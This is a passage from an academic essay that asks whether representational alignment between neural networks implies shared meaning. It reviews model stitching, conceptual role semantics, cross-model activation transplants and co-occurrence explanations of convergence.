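Bansal and colleagues joined layers at matching depths. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tried every combination of layers in 16 small image networks. Late layers of the sender worked well when stitched into much earlier positions in the receiver, although the researchers had expected each layer to work well in only one or two places. Stitching early layers into much later positions generally failed.

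A receiver's second layer might normally pass on information about edges and textures. Surprisingly, the layers after it can also use activations from near the end of another network, where much of that detail may be gone. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers may retain more detail than researchers think, or that the map may produce unusual activations that push the receiver towards the right class. They compared the stitched activations with those the receiver normally produces, but the differences were too small to confirm the second explanation.

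Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for it. They compared two ways of choosing the map T, where b(x) is the vector that the receiver itself would produce at the cut:

- **Task loss matching** minimises the errors in the final answers, g(T(a(x))).
- **Direct matching** minimises the average distance between T(a(x)) and b(x).

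They trained separate detectors to recognise activations unlike those a given layer normally produces. With task loss matching, the detectors could usually tell the stitched activations from the receiver's own, often perfectly, even though the combined network was accurate. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started from the ideal map, which changed nothing. When direct matching gave good accuracy, its activations looked normal.

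Balogh and Jelasity also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test and added a version within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. They used ten copies of ResNet-18 (a standard image network) and ten of a small vision transformer.

| Method | Layer matched to itself, ResNet-18 | Layer matched to itself, transformer | Matched across seeds, ResNet-18 | Matched across seeds, transformer |
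|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

The first two columns may exaggerate the problem with task loss matching, because when several layers all reach nearly full accuracy, tiny differences decide which one comes first. The abnormal activations are more serious, because they mean that a receiver can give the right answers without receiving anything like its usual representations.

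Direct matching has the opposite weakness. It fits every direction in the receiver's activations, including those that later layers ignore, and it can neglect a small direction that matters greatly. Csiszárik and colleagues found that its accuracy collapsed at several layers where task loss matching worked. Balogh and Jelasity's direct matching results for transformers across seeds are also barely better than guessing, so the method doesn't solve the problem for every architecture.

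### Networks that rely on different cues

A network can get the right answer for an unintended reason. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether stitching would reveal this. They used images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to classify by the digit's shape while the colours varied at random, and another learned to classify by colour while the digits varied at random.

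They then stitched the colour network into the shape network using images in which every digit had its own colour. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone. By the usual standard, the two networks were fully compatible.

In a further experiment, Smith and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the map was recovering shape information still present in the colour network. They trained a sender on plain patches of colour, with no digits, and stitched it into a network that had learned only from grey digits. The map learned to turn each colour into activations that the receiver classified as a particular digit. The stitched network was 100% accurate on the colour patches, compared with 99% for the receiver on real digits.

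They also replaced the sender with random numbers, picking a random vector for each class and adding noise to it to make thousands of examples. These stitched successfully into the digit network and into later layers of a network trained on ImageNet. They also stitched a digit network to itself, training the map so that the stitched network classified every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. This worked too, especially in the later layers.

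Geometry explains these results. Suppose the sender maps the inputs of each of ten classes to a tight cluster. In a space of at least nine dimensions, the ten cluster centres will normally be affinely independent, so an affine map can send them to any ten points. We can therefore send each centre to an activation vector that makes the receiver give the desired answer for that class. If the clusters are tight enough, the receiver will also give the desired answer for nearly all the inputs. This works whether the clusters came from shapes, colours or a random number generator.

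Smith and colleagues also attribute their results largely to clustering. Stitching accuracy fell when they made the classes harder to separate by adding more noise to the random clusters.

Most of these experiments depart from the original test because the map learns a task that the receiver never learned. The first coloured-digit experiment is an exception, since both networks already did well on the images used for stitching, but stitching still failed to reveal that they relied on different cues. Smith and colleagues also found that stitching a network to itself could raise its accuracy, which weakens Bansal and colleagues' inference that a sender has better representations if it improves the receiver.

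### Two stricter tests

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose checking which differences between inputs each network ignores. For each training photograph, they adjust random noise until the sender represents the resulting image almost exactly as it represents the photograph. They train the map on these artificial images, using the receiver's responses to them as the target, and then test it on ordinary photographs.

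If both networks ignore the same differences, the receiver will respond to an artificial image much as it does to the original, and the map will also work on ordinary photographs. If the receiver responds differently to the two images, the map learns the wrong correspondence.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with a sender trained on photographs in which a single coloured pixel revealed the class. Under ordinary stitching, its deeper layers appeared highly similar to those of a normal network. Under the stricter test, the similarity fell to chance. Networks that differed only in seed scored higher, but still lower than a network compared with itself.

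A poor score on this test isn't conclusive, because the artificial images may be unlike anything either network was trained on. Two networks might respond alike to every real photograph but differently to patterns generated from noise. Scores were higher between networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images, which is consistent with this concern. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of functional similarity to check their test against.

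In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue that stitching has to work in both directions. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if, once you know one of them, the other adds no information about the right answer. They prove that this holds exactly when each can be stitched into the other without loss.

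A map can rearrange information about the answer but can't restore what the sending network has lost, so if A stitches perfectly into C, then A contains all of C's information about the answer. Showing the reverse requires a second stitch, from C into A. The proof assumes that the later layers use their normal input as well as possible and that the map can be as complex as necessary. If the map must be affine, the result applies only to information that an affine map can make available.

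Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from image networks and found that stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. Networks also looked more alike when they had to sort images into 20 broad groups than when they had to sort them into the 100 narrower classes within those groups.

The two-way requirement rules out the toy network that can't tell dogs from cats and most of the mismatched layers that Hernandez and colleagues found, but it doesn't rule out networks that rely on different cues. When every digit has its own colour, colour and shape each fully determine the answer, so a representation of colour and a representation of shape count as functionally similar by definition. Smith and colleagues found that the shape and colour networks could be stitched in both directions at some layers.

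### Cows on grass and camels on sand

Suppose two networks classify photographs of cows and camels. The first uses the animal's shape and is right 97% of the time on any background. The second uses only the ground, and outputs "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. If 95% of ordinary photographs show the animal on its usual ground, the second is right on 95% of them.

We can stitch the background network and the shape network together in both directions, using ordinary photographs to train the map. We assume that the background network's layer contains no information about shape, the shape network's layer contains none about the ground, and the map passes on each sending network's distinction perfectly.

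| Network | Ordinary photographs | Every animal on the wrong ground |
|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 97% | 97% |
| Background alone | 95% | 0% |
| Background sender, shape receiver | 95% | 0% |
| Shape sender, background receiver | 97% | 97% |

On ordinary photographs, stitching lowers accuracy by 2 points in one direction and raises it by 2 points in the other. Bansal and colleagues found drops as large as this between networks that differed only in random seed. Yet these two networks always disagree about photographs of a cow on a beach. In both stitched networks, the sender determines which cue the network follows, and the receiver turns a two-way distinction into a label.

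To expose the difference, the researcher has to keep the map fixed while changing the photographs. Retraining the map on cows on sand and camels on grass would let it learn the opposite pairing, and stitching would appear to succeed again. Retraining it on photographs with random backgrounds could also mislead, because the map might extract any shape information that the background network retains but never uses.

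Direct matching might reveal the difference using only ordinary photographs. The shape network's activations probably vary with the animal's pose and outline, which can't be predicted from the ground beneath it. The map would therefore make large errors in reproducing those activations, even when the combined network gave the right label.

### What success and failure show about use

The second premise of the argument from convergence to shared meaning is that the alignment extends to how the networks use their representations. Successful stitching supports part of this premise by showing that the receiver can use distinctions in the sender's activations to do a particular task on a particular range of inputs. It doesn't show that the sender uses those distinctions in the same way, or that both networks draw them for the same reasons. The evidence is stronger if stitching works in both directions,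 produces normal activations in the receiver, and still works on inputs where cues that usually occur together no longer do.

A failed stitch is hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two representations are *not* functionally similar, since it trains the map directly to perform the task. But training may miss a map that works. Stitching can also fail because the sender is bad at the task. Smith and colleagues could not stitch a network trained on artificially textured images into an ordinary ImageNet network by their stricter standard, and they suspect that the first network's lower accuracy was the cause. Failure counts against the second premise mainly when the sender is good at the task and the same training method succeeds on a pair known to match.

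Nearly all this evidence comes from image classifiers with a limited number of labels, so an affine map can easily send each cluster to the right place. Language models should provide a harder test because they may have to choose among tens of thousands of tokens and respond differently to a vast number of contexts. An affine map from 4,096 dimensions can send at most 4,097 independent points to arbitrary destinations. Researchers already use affine maps to transfer probes and features between language models. If such a map works on text very different from the text used to fit it, its success is much less likely to come from rearranging clusters.

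## Whether aligned representations play the same conceptual role

Stitching tests whether one network's later layers can perform a particular task using another network's activations. A conceptual role covers much more than one task, so two networks could pass a stitching test on naming animals and still produce quite different conclusions about those animals.

### What a role is inside a network

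Block's account of conceptual role runs from sensory input through reasoning to behaviour. For a representation in a neural network, the equivalent would be:

- the inputs and earlier internal states that produce it
- the later representations that it helps to produce
- the outputs that it makes more or less likely

A language model might produce a similar vector at the word "whale" and at the phrase "the largest animal in the sea". Later layers might use the "whale" vector to add information about breathing air, and the model might then assign a higher probability to "mammal" than to "fish" after the words "a whale is a". The vector's conceptual role also includes what would happen in other circumstances, such as how these outputs would change if a researcher altered the vector.

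For a model trained only on text, the inputs and outputs of a conceptual role are both words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism, the view that inferences fix meanings, requires some contact with the world. Someone who says "this is a cat" in front of a cat connects perception to language, and other connections link language to action. Two text-only models both lack these connections, so they don't differ in this respect. But a vision model and a language model have different inputs and usually different outputs, so they can share at most the part of a conceptual role that lies between input and output.

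### Piantadosi and Hill's case

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that language models probably have conceptual roles like ours in many respects. They are responding to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argue that a system trained only on text can't acquire meanings. Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that learns to imitate two people by listening in on their messages, but has never come across a coconut and couldn't pick one out.

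Piantadosi and Hill reply that what a word refers to doesn't determine the concept. We would recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, one larger than a house, or one that intelligent ants made from pheromones, even if we had never considered such a thing. The concept of a stamp depends on its connections to paying, letters and delivery. Most people who understand f = ma can say little about what mass ultimately is, but they know how force, mass and acceleration constrain each other. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, one that matters for some concepts but not others.

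"Meaning without reference in large language models" argues that a model can learn conceptual roles from text because people's use of concepts produced the text. A learner can sometimes infer a cause from its effects, as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. On this view, researchers can't determine what meanings a model has from its architecture, training data or objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

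Some of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence is about how models use words. If a model assigns a high probability to the statement that people attach stamps to letters so that the letters can be delivered, it has part of the conceptual role of "stamp". Other evidence is geometric. The distances between word vectors resemble human judgements of similarity, and researchers have aligned word vectors from different languages well enough to translate words without a dictionary.

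The geometric evidence supports a claim about roles only if the arrangement of the vectors reflects how the network uses them. Piantadosi and Hill's own example from logic shows why this is a further assumption. They say that a symbol means AND only if it interacts properly with TRUE and FALSE. A network might place OR right beside AND because the two symbols appear in the same kinds of formula, but the distance between them doesn't determine that "TRUE AND FALSE" has to come out false and "TRUE OR FALSE" has to come out true.

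### Whether matching geometry is enough

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this question in the simplest networks that have an internal representation. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W₁ to get a hidden vector, then multiplies that vector by W₂ to get the output:

Output = W₂W₁x

If we keep W₁ and change W₂, the outputs change but the hidden vectors don't. We can also change the hidden vectors without changing any output, by multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse.

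Braun and colleagues worked out all the weights that solve a given task as well as possible. For a task that required placing items in a hierarchy of categories, they found weights that solved it perfectly even though the items' hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant. In a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits, they made the hidden activations for 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants, and the network still gave every training image the same label as before.

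These examples show only what is possible, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce such geometries. Braun and colleagues therefore looked for a requirement that would tie a network's geometry to its task. They found that resistance to noise in the weights does this, while performing well on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs do not.

The smallest possible network shows why. Suppose it has one input with the value 1, one hidden neuron and a correct output of 1. Any two weights with w₁ × w₂ = 1 will work. Now add independent random errors e₁ and e₂ to the weights, each with mean 0 and variance σ². The error in the output is:

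(w₁ + e₁)(w₂ + e₂) − 1 = w₂e₁ + w₁e₂ + e₁e₂

If independent, zero-mean noise with variance σ² is added to the weights w₁ and w₂, the average squared change in their product is σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴. The first term is 2σ² when both weights are 1 and 100.01σ² when they are 10 and 0.1, although the product is 1 in both cases. The network with small, balanced weights is therefore more robust. In larger linear networks, maximizing this robustness determines the hidden vectors up to a rotation or reflection, so two networks that are as robust as possible on the same task must have matching geometry.

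Many researchers think ordinary training favours small weights, so networks with the same function may often have similar geometry too. Braun and colleagues suggest that this kind of pressure could explain why separately trained networks align.

However, we still can't infer a network's function from its geometry. In Braun and colleagues' formula, the robust network's hidden geometry depends on the correct answers only through how those answers relate to each other. Suppose we train a second network on the same inputs but swap the labels "dog" and "cat". The answers still relate to each other in the same way, so the hidden geometry is identical, but the two networks give opposite labels to dogs and cats.

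### Usama and Chang's evidence from language models

*Convergence Without Understanding* reports a similar separation in real language models. Besides the 14 models compared earlier, Usama and Chang tested two with about 70 billion parameters. Among the 800 problems, they called a problem hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it and easy if at least ten did. They also divided each model's layers at a "decision" point and compared trained models with untrained ones.

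| Comparison | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| Hard problems | 0.897 |
| Easy problems | 0.830 |
| Hard problems, mathematics only | 0.76 |
| Easy problems, mathematics only | 0.89 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |

Usama and Chang conclude that models encode a question in similar ways but reason about it differently. They suggest that mathematics is an exception because it has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly. They admit that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result.

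The difference between hard and easy problems is the least secure of these findings. There are only 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones, few enough for chance to inflate raw CKA. The inflation could differ between the two groups, less because of their sizes than because the vectors in one may be more varied. If the effective dimension were 50 for hard problems and 30 for easy ones, the chance baselines would be about 0.20 and 0.12. The effect would be smaller for scores near 0.9, but it could still matter because the gap between hard and easy problems is only 0.067.

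Part of the overall gap could also come from how clearly the models separate the subjects, if the hard and easy groups contain different proportions of each. The gap was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for common misconceptions, 0.007 for everyday situations and −0.122 for mathematics, an average of only 0.02.

Other checks support the finding. Width inflates neighbour overlap much less than it inflates CKA, and overlap was still higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584). However, the paper reports these figures for five neighbours in one place and ten in another. The CKA gap was similar in the two largest models. It was wider in four base models, at 0.962 for hard problems and 0.827 for easy ones, even though the easy group had fewer inputs, which should have inflated its score more. The models may well align better on problems they fail, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

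The fall from 0.875 to 0.274 is much too large to dismiss in the same way, but it may not show that the models reason differently. Usama and Chang placed the decision point at the layer where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct, and a model may not have chosen an answer by then. All the vectors come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The final layers prepare a prediction in the model's own vocabulary, so they could differ even if the models reasoned alike. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

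Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answers would be correct, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. They then removed the directions in the activations that best predicted correctness. This changed only 1.5% of answers, but the test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. In a larger test, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models, 5.5% of answers changed.

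This is a warning that two models can share information that has little effect on the answers of either. It doesn't show that most of what they share has so little effect. A direction that predicts correctness may just reflect the question's difficulty, which a model doesn't need to know to work out the answer. Removing what the models share about the question's topic might have changed many more answers. Switching off a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, changed up to 63% of answers in one model, but the head may have been important for something else.

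The comparison with untrained models gives the clearest reason not to treat CKA as a measure of shared roles. Untrained models have learned nothing about whales or mammals, yet they scored 0.864 with each other. Usama and Chang also suggest that training makes models less similar, but the evidence for this is mixed. Parra found the opposite for models trained on the same simple stories. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared two models from different makers and found that training lowered their CKA from about 0.8 to below 0.02 but raised their neighbour overlap from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. He suspects that a few very large activations in the trained models distort CKA. In Usama and Chang's study, however, neighbour overlap, like CKA, was higher before training.

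Usama and Chang inferred the disagreement on reasoning mentioned in their paper's title largely from the geometry of the models' late layers, without comparing the models' reasoning step by step. This inference assumes that different geometry means different reasoning.

Geometry and behaviour may still be related. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) tested two Qwen models in many languages. When a model answered questions more similarly in two languages, it also tended to represent translated sentences in those languages more similarly. The comparison is within single models and shows only a correlation, but it suggests that geometry can be a clue to how a model uses its representations.

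### Whether matching geometry is necessary

The elephant networks show that two networks can do the same thing with very different geometry. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, found a milder version in networks trained in the ordinary way. A recurrent network takes its input one step at a time and updates a running state at each step. The researchers trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three small tasks, varying the architecture, the size, the random seed and the activation function (the fixed function applied to each weighted sum).

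In one task, the network received three signals, each occasionally +1 or −1 and otherwise 0. It had to keep reporting each signal's last nonzero value. A typical network had eight stable states, one for each possible combination of these values. The role of the state for (+1, +1, −1) is to arise when those were the latest values, produce them as output, and give way to the state for (−1, +1, −1) if the first signal becomes −1.

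The geometry of the networks' states differed systematically between architectures and activation functions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues then studied the dynamics by finding each network's fixed points, the states that don't change while the input is constant. They started the network near each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it ended up. This gave a diagram of states and transitions for each network, and the diagrams were very similar across architectures.

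So networks can organise states and transitions in the same way and still have a low similarity score. In another of the tasks, trained and untrained networks with the same activation function could even score as more similar than two trained networks with different activation functions. A low score is therefore poor evidence that two representations have different roles.

The result has limits. The researchers left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These were fewer than 10% of the networks, but they may have been the ones that worked differently. When the task was to add up one of two noisy signals, the arrangement of fixed points still varied with the activation function. The networks in the memory task also shared some geometry, since all of them traced out roughly the corners of a cube. And a task that requires exactly eight memories leaves much less room for different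 roles than the ordinary use of a word like "whale" does.

### What else might fix a meaning

Philosophers disagree about whether conceptual roles are the right thing to compare. Fodor's disjunction problem is one reason to look beyond geometry. If both dogs and badly lit horses trigger a representation, a theory of meaning has to explain why it means "dog" rather than "dog or badly lit horse."

Landau and Keren discuss an answer from teleosemantics, the view that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On the classical version, associated with Ruth Millikan, evolution supplies the function. An animal's dog-detecting state evolved because it helped with dogs, so its response to a horse is a mistake. Donald Davidson's Swampman poses a difficulty for this version. Swampman is an exact duplicate of a living person, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. He would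 behave just like the original, but evolution has given his states no functions. Language models have no evolutionary history either.

Nicholas Shea's version allows functions to come from learning as well. A state can acquire content once it reliably contributes to success, and the content depends partly on how later parts of the system use it. The theory can therefore apply to neural networks, but the ambiguity remains. A language model succeeds in training by predicting text, so a state might have the function of tracking dogs or of tracking contexts in which words about dogs are likely. Two aligned models would have the same ambiguity.

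A state's conceptual role gives some evidence of what it represents. If a badly lit horse activates the state and the network then predicts barking, the natural interpretation is that the network has mistaken the horse for a dog. A critic could still reinterpret the prediction as "barking or whatever badly lit horses do". But each further consequence the network draws makes such reinterpretations more contrived, whereas another measurement of the distance between representations does nothing to rule them out.

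Ramidi and Scharp place the source of meaning outside the network. Their Representational Alignment Hypothesis is that vectors from different languages and modalities have a common structure. They distinguish this from the stronger claims that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They defend only the basic hypothesis and reject the last claim. Words such as "and" and "if" are part of the common structure but don't seem to describe anything in the world.

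Their idea that human experience gives words both their patterns of co-occurrence and their meanings is a theory in metasemantics, the study of why expressions have the meanings they do. In an example they take from Anders Søgaard, people describing a hike tend to use "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together. If such patterns, with the right causes, are enough for meaning, two aligned models could mean the same thing by "whale" even if only one used its vector for the word to draw any conclusions about mammals.

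A defender of conceptual roles can object that "hot" and "cold" appear in very similar contexts but support opposite conclusions. Ramidi and Scharp could reply that the vectors for the two words are similar but not identical, and that the remaining difference encodes the contrast. But whether a network uses that difference is a question about the role the difference plays in the network.

*Reality and Practice*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses Wittgenstein's later work to interpret convergence in terms of relations. It accepts the evidence that models converge but points out that the mathematics only compares relations between inputs, which does not require an ideal reality behind them. It argues that models converge on a "relational system of use", meaning the human practices that connect words and images at a particular time.

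The relational reading fits the mathematics better than Platonism does, but "use" here means how people use words. A network's vectors can encode information about how people use the word "whale" even if most of that information has no effect on its later layers. The relational reading therefore doesn't show that two networks use their vectors in the same way.

Reference may not require matching roles or matching geometry. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that language models may inherit reference from the people whose writing they learn from, much as we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him. Two models might then refer to the same animals even if their representations had little in common, and alignment would not be much evidence of shared reference.

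### Two networks with the same map of animals

Suppose networks F and G have exactly the same vectors at one layer:

| Word | Vector in both networks |
|---|---|
| "whale" | (1, 2) |
| "mouse" | (1, −2) |
| "shark" | (−1, 2) |
| "minnow" | (−1, −2) |

The first number separates mammals from fish, and the second separates large animals from small ones. Network F uses the first number to answer questions about whether an animal is a mammal. Network G does not use that number, because it has a stored list of answers for familiar words, and the information on the list bypasses this layer. Both networks use the second number to answer questions about size.

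Every similarity measure gives the two networks a perfect score. A probe can read "mammal" from either network's vectors with perfect accuracy. Stitching works in both directions because the exchanged vectors are identical. The networks also give the same answers about all four animals.

F and G behave differently when we change a vector or add a word. If we replace the vector for "whale" with (−1, 2), the vector for "shark", but leave the word in the question unchanged, F now classifies a whale as a non-mammal, while G still classifies it as a mammal. Or suppose we introduce a new word by explaining that a vaquita is a small relative of the whale, and both networks give it the vector (1, −1). F classifies a vaquita as a mammal, but G has no entry for it on the list.

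The vector and the list in G may together form a representation with the right role, at least for familiar words, since the whole system gets from "whale" to "mammal". But the part of G that aligns with F isn't the part that supports this inference, so the alignment doesn't explain why F and G agree about mammals.

A better objection is that training would be unlikely to preserve a distinction the network never used. In Braun and colleagues' most robust networks, information irrelevant to the task disappears from the hidden layer. If G had learned its vectors, the first number would probably contribute to something, such as predicting words about fur or milk, and F and G would then share part of a role. This is a good reason to expect some connection between geometry and use in trained networks, but it doesn't show which inferences two networks share.

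### Transplanting a state

Researchers can test whether aligned representations play the same conceptual role by mapping a state from one network into another and observing the effect. Unlike ordinary stitching, this changes only one representation while the rest of the receiving network runs on its own input.

Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small nonlinear network to map one language model's activations to another's, and tested this on three pairs of models. For all three pairs, the mapped state was closer to the correct candidate than to the 19 others 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. He then put the mapped state for a question into the receiving model while it processed the bare prompt "Answer:", and checked whether the resulting text was closest to that question.

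Cárdenas Piepereit transferred activation patterns from one model to another. The transfer from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini worked in 7 of 30 trials, and in none when he used the pattern for a different question. Transfers from either of these models to Mistral-7B never worked. The 30 trials for each pair used only ten questions, three times each, so even the positive result is tentative. He describes the result as the transfer of a vehicle, an activation pattern that affects the output, and not of a meaning. This description fits, since producing text on the right topic is much less than drawing the right conclusions.

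In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) came closer to testing inference. They used questions that require combining several facts, and mapped states from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model into a 410-million-parameter receiver. The mapped states had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the receiver's own. The receiver answered 8.8% of questions correctly by itself, but less than 1% when mapped states replaced its own, even after the researchers corrected the mapped states' length. Putting the receiver's own states back in the same way changed nothing, so the replacement procedure didn't cause the drop.

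This shows that a very close match can still be unusable. It is weak evidence about whether the models' representations play the same conceptual role, because neither model was likely to be good at the task. Adding a small amount of the mapped state to the receiver's own state, instead of replacing it, gave 9.3%, which was not a reliable improvement. But a small model's state may have contained no useful reasoning to pass on.

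A better test would use conclusions that both models already reach reliably:

1. In the first model, ask a range of questions about a shark, such as whether it is a mammal, breathes air, is large or lives in the sea. Replace its state for "shark" with its own state for "whale" and record which answers change.
2. Do the same in the second model, using its own states.
3. Fit a simple map between the two models on other words, without using any of the questions.
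4. Map the first model's state for "whale" into the second model in place of "shark", and record the changes again.
5. Repeat the transplant with the mapped state for another animal and with a random vector of the same length.

If the two states play similar roles, the same answers should change in the first, second and fourth steps. For example, the answer about being a mammal should change, while the answer about living in the sea should not. The controls should produce different changes. Transplanting states in the other direction would check whether the result depends on which model receives the state.

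The test gives the right result for F and G. Replacing "shark" with "whale" changes F's answer about mammals but not G's, whichever network supplies the vector. Swapping "whale" and "mouse" changes both networks' answers about size. F and G therefore share the part of the role that concerns size, but not the part that concerns mammals.

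## Whether shared training data explains the alignment

Independently trained networks may align simply because their training data contained the same patterns. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that modern language models can't be completely independent, because their training datasets overlap.

The networks might have similar representations because they trained on the same documents, or because different documents have the same statistics. Researchers can test the first explanation by training each network on different documents. Shared statistics are harder to treat as an alternative to shared meaning, because the statistics of a text come from the way people use words.

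### From co-occurrence to a table of similarities

Huh and colleagues work out mathematically how co-occurrence could make networks converge. They offer this in support of their hypothesis, to show how a network for images and a network for text could reach the same representation. The argument uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than chance predicts:

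PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose we pick pairs of observations made at nearly the same time. The first observation is of rain in 5% of the pairs, the second is of an umbrella in 4%, and 1% of the pairs have both. If rain and umbrellas were unrelated, we would expect both in 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of the pairs. They occur together five times as often as that, so their PMI is ln 5, or about 1.61. Unrelated things have a PMI of zero, and things that occur together less often than if they were unrelated have a negative PMI.

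The argument is about contrastive learners, which are networks that learn to distinguish pairs of observations made close together from pairs picked at random. It runs as follows:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events. Two observations form a genuine pair if their events happened within a set time of each other.
2. The learner gives each observation a vector. It uses the inner product of two vectors as its estimate of the log odds that the pair is genuine.
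3. Suppose half the pairs are genuine. Rain with an umbrella makes up 1% of the genuine pairs and 0.2% of the random ones, so the odds that such a pair is genuine are 5 to 1. The best inner product is therefore ln 5, which is the PMI. A different mix of genuine and random pairs would add the same constant to every inner product.
4. Now suppose that a camera records every event as an image and a writer records it as a word, with a different image and a different word for each event. Rain and umbrellas then occur together equally often in the images and in the words, so their PMI is the same in both.
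5. The image learner and the text learner therefore end up with the same table of inner products, apart from the constant.

Even the constant cancels out when we calculate distances, because the squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their inner products with themselves minus twice their inner product with each other. An ideal image learner and an ideal text learner would therefore agree on every distance and have a CKA of 1. Real vision and language models fall far short, since they agree on which inputs are near each other but at best roughly on how far apart they are.

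### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires each event to have exactly one image and one word, and different events never to share either. Photographs can distinguish a running dog from a sleeping one, but the word "dog" covers both. Suppose that running dogs and sleeping dogs each have a probability of 0.02, and balls 0.05. Running dogs and balls occur together with probability 0.005, and sleeping dogs and balls with probability 0.0002. The image learner then records two PMIs, 1.61 for balls with running dogs and −1.61 for balls with sleeping dogs. The text learner records only one, 0.96 for "ball" with "dog". The requirement also rules out synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch", which are two words for the same thing.

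Even in this ideal world, a learner may not be able to reproduce the PMI table exactly. Huh and colleagues prove that it can in a special case, where no two different observations occur together more often than chance and all such pairs have nearly the same PMI. This excludes pairs like rain and umbrellas, which occur together more often than chance. They describe the condition as somewhat strict and note that networks could converge without matching the table exactly.

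Bangachev and colleagues doubt that PMI explains alignment in practice. The PMI table may differ between datasets and between modalities. It would also cover billions of observations, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that it is simple enough to fit in a model's vectors, which have at most a few thousand dimensions. In models such as CLIP, training also adjusts a scaling factor for the inner products, which changes the best solution. It is unclear why PMI should matter for language models, since most of them learn to predict the next token rather than to pick out genuine pairs.

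The derivation uses the probabilities of events but does not depend on what the events are. Huh and colleagues say that an event can be any variable that indexes observations, without further physical meaning. The same steps would therefore work for an illustrated novel whose pictures and text depict things that never happened. As *Reality and Practice* points out, the derivation yields only a co-occurrence statistic of whatever process generated the data.

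### Colour in pictures and in words

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. For vision, they took 300,000 samples of pixel colours lying within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and calculated the PMI of every pair of colours. They arranged the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with a high PMI lay close together.

For the language side, they took 20 colour words that people had used to name colour samples. They put each word into three simple sentences and ran these through two language models, one trained to predict missing words and the other trained by contrastive learning. They used the distances between the resulting vectors to produce two more three-dimensional layouts. All three layouts roughly matched a standard colour space, designed to represent how people see differences between colours, after each layout was rotated, shifted, rescaled and, where necessary,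 reflected.

The agreement is striking because the language models received no pixels. But it tests the explanation directly only for vision, where the layout comes from actual co-occurrence counts. The language layouts come from trained models, which may have learned more than which colour words occur together. A stricter test would also calculate PMI from the text.

The two patterns may also have different causes. Neighbouring pixels often belong to one surface, where the colour changes gradually with the light, while people write about colours partly according to how they see them. The layouts could match because human vision is adapted to the same surfaces that appear in the photographs. The world would then be a cause of both patterns, directly in the photographs and through human vision in the text.

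### Varying the examples and the task

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared task. They trained pairs of small networks with the same architecture and varied the overlap between their training examples from none to all. The networks included image classifiers and language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories. Representational similarity, measured by CKA, generally rose with the overlap, including on kinds of data that neither network had trained on.

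To vary only the task, they made images that each contained a digit and a shape and also varied in colour. Both networks in a pair trained on the same images, but the labels could differ. In the least similar pairs, one network classified the shape and the other the digit. In others, the labels shared one attribute, such as shape and digit for one network and shape and colour for the other. In the most similar pairs, both networks classified all three attributes. CKA rose as the tasks became more alike, so the same data can produce different representations when networks are trained on different tasks.

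However, the tasks also became more detailed, from 8 or 10 possible labels to 800. A network that must name every attribute has to keep information about all of them, and two such networks might look more alike for that reason. Comparing a pair of networks that both name only the shape with a pair that each name a different attribute would separate the two effects.

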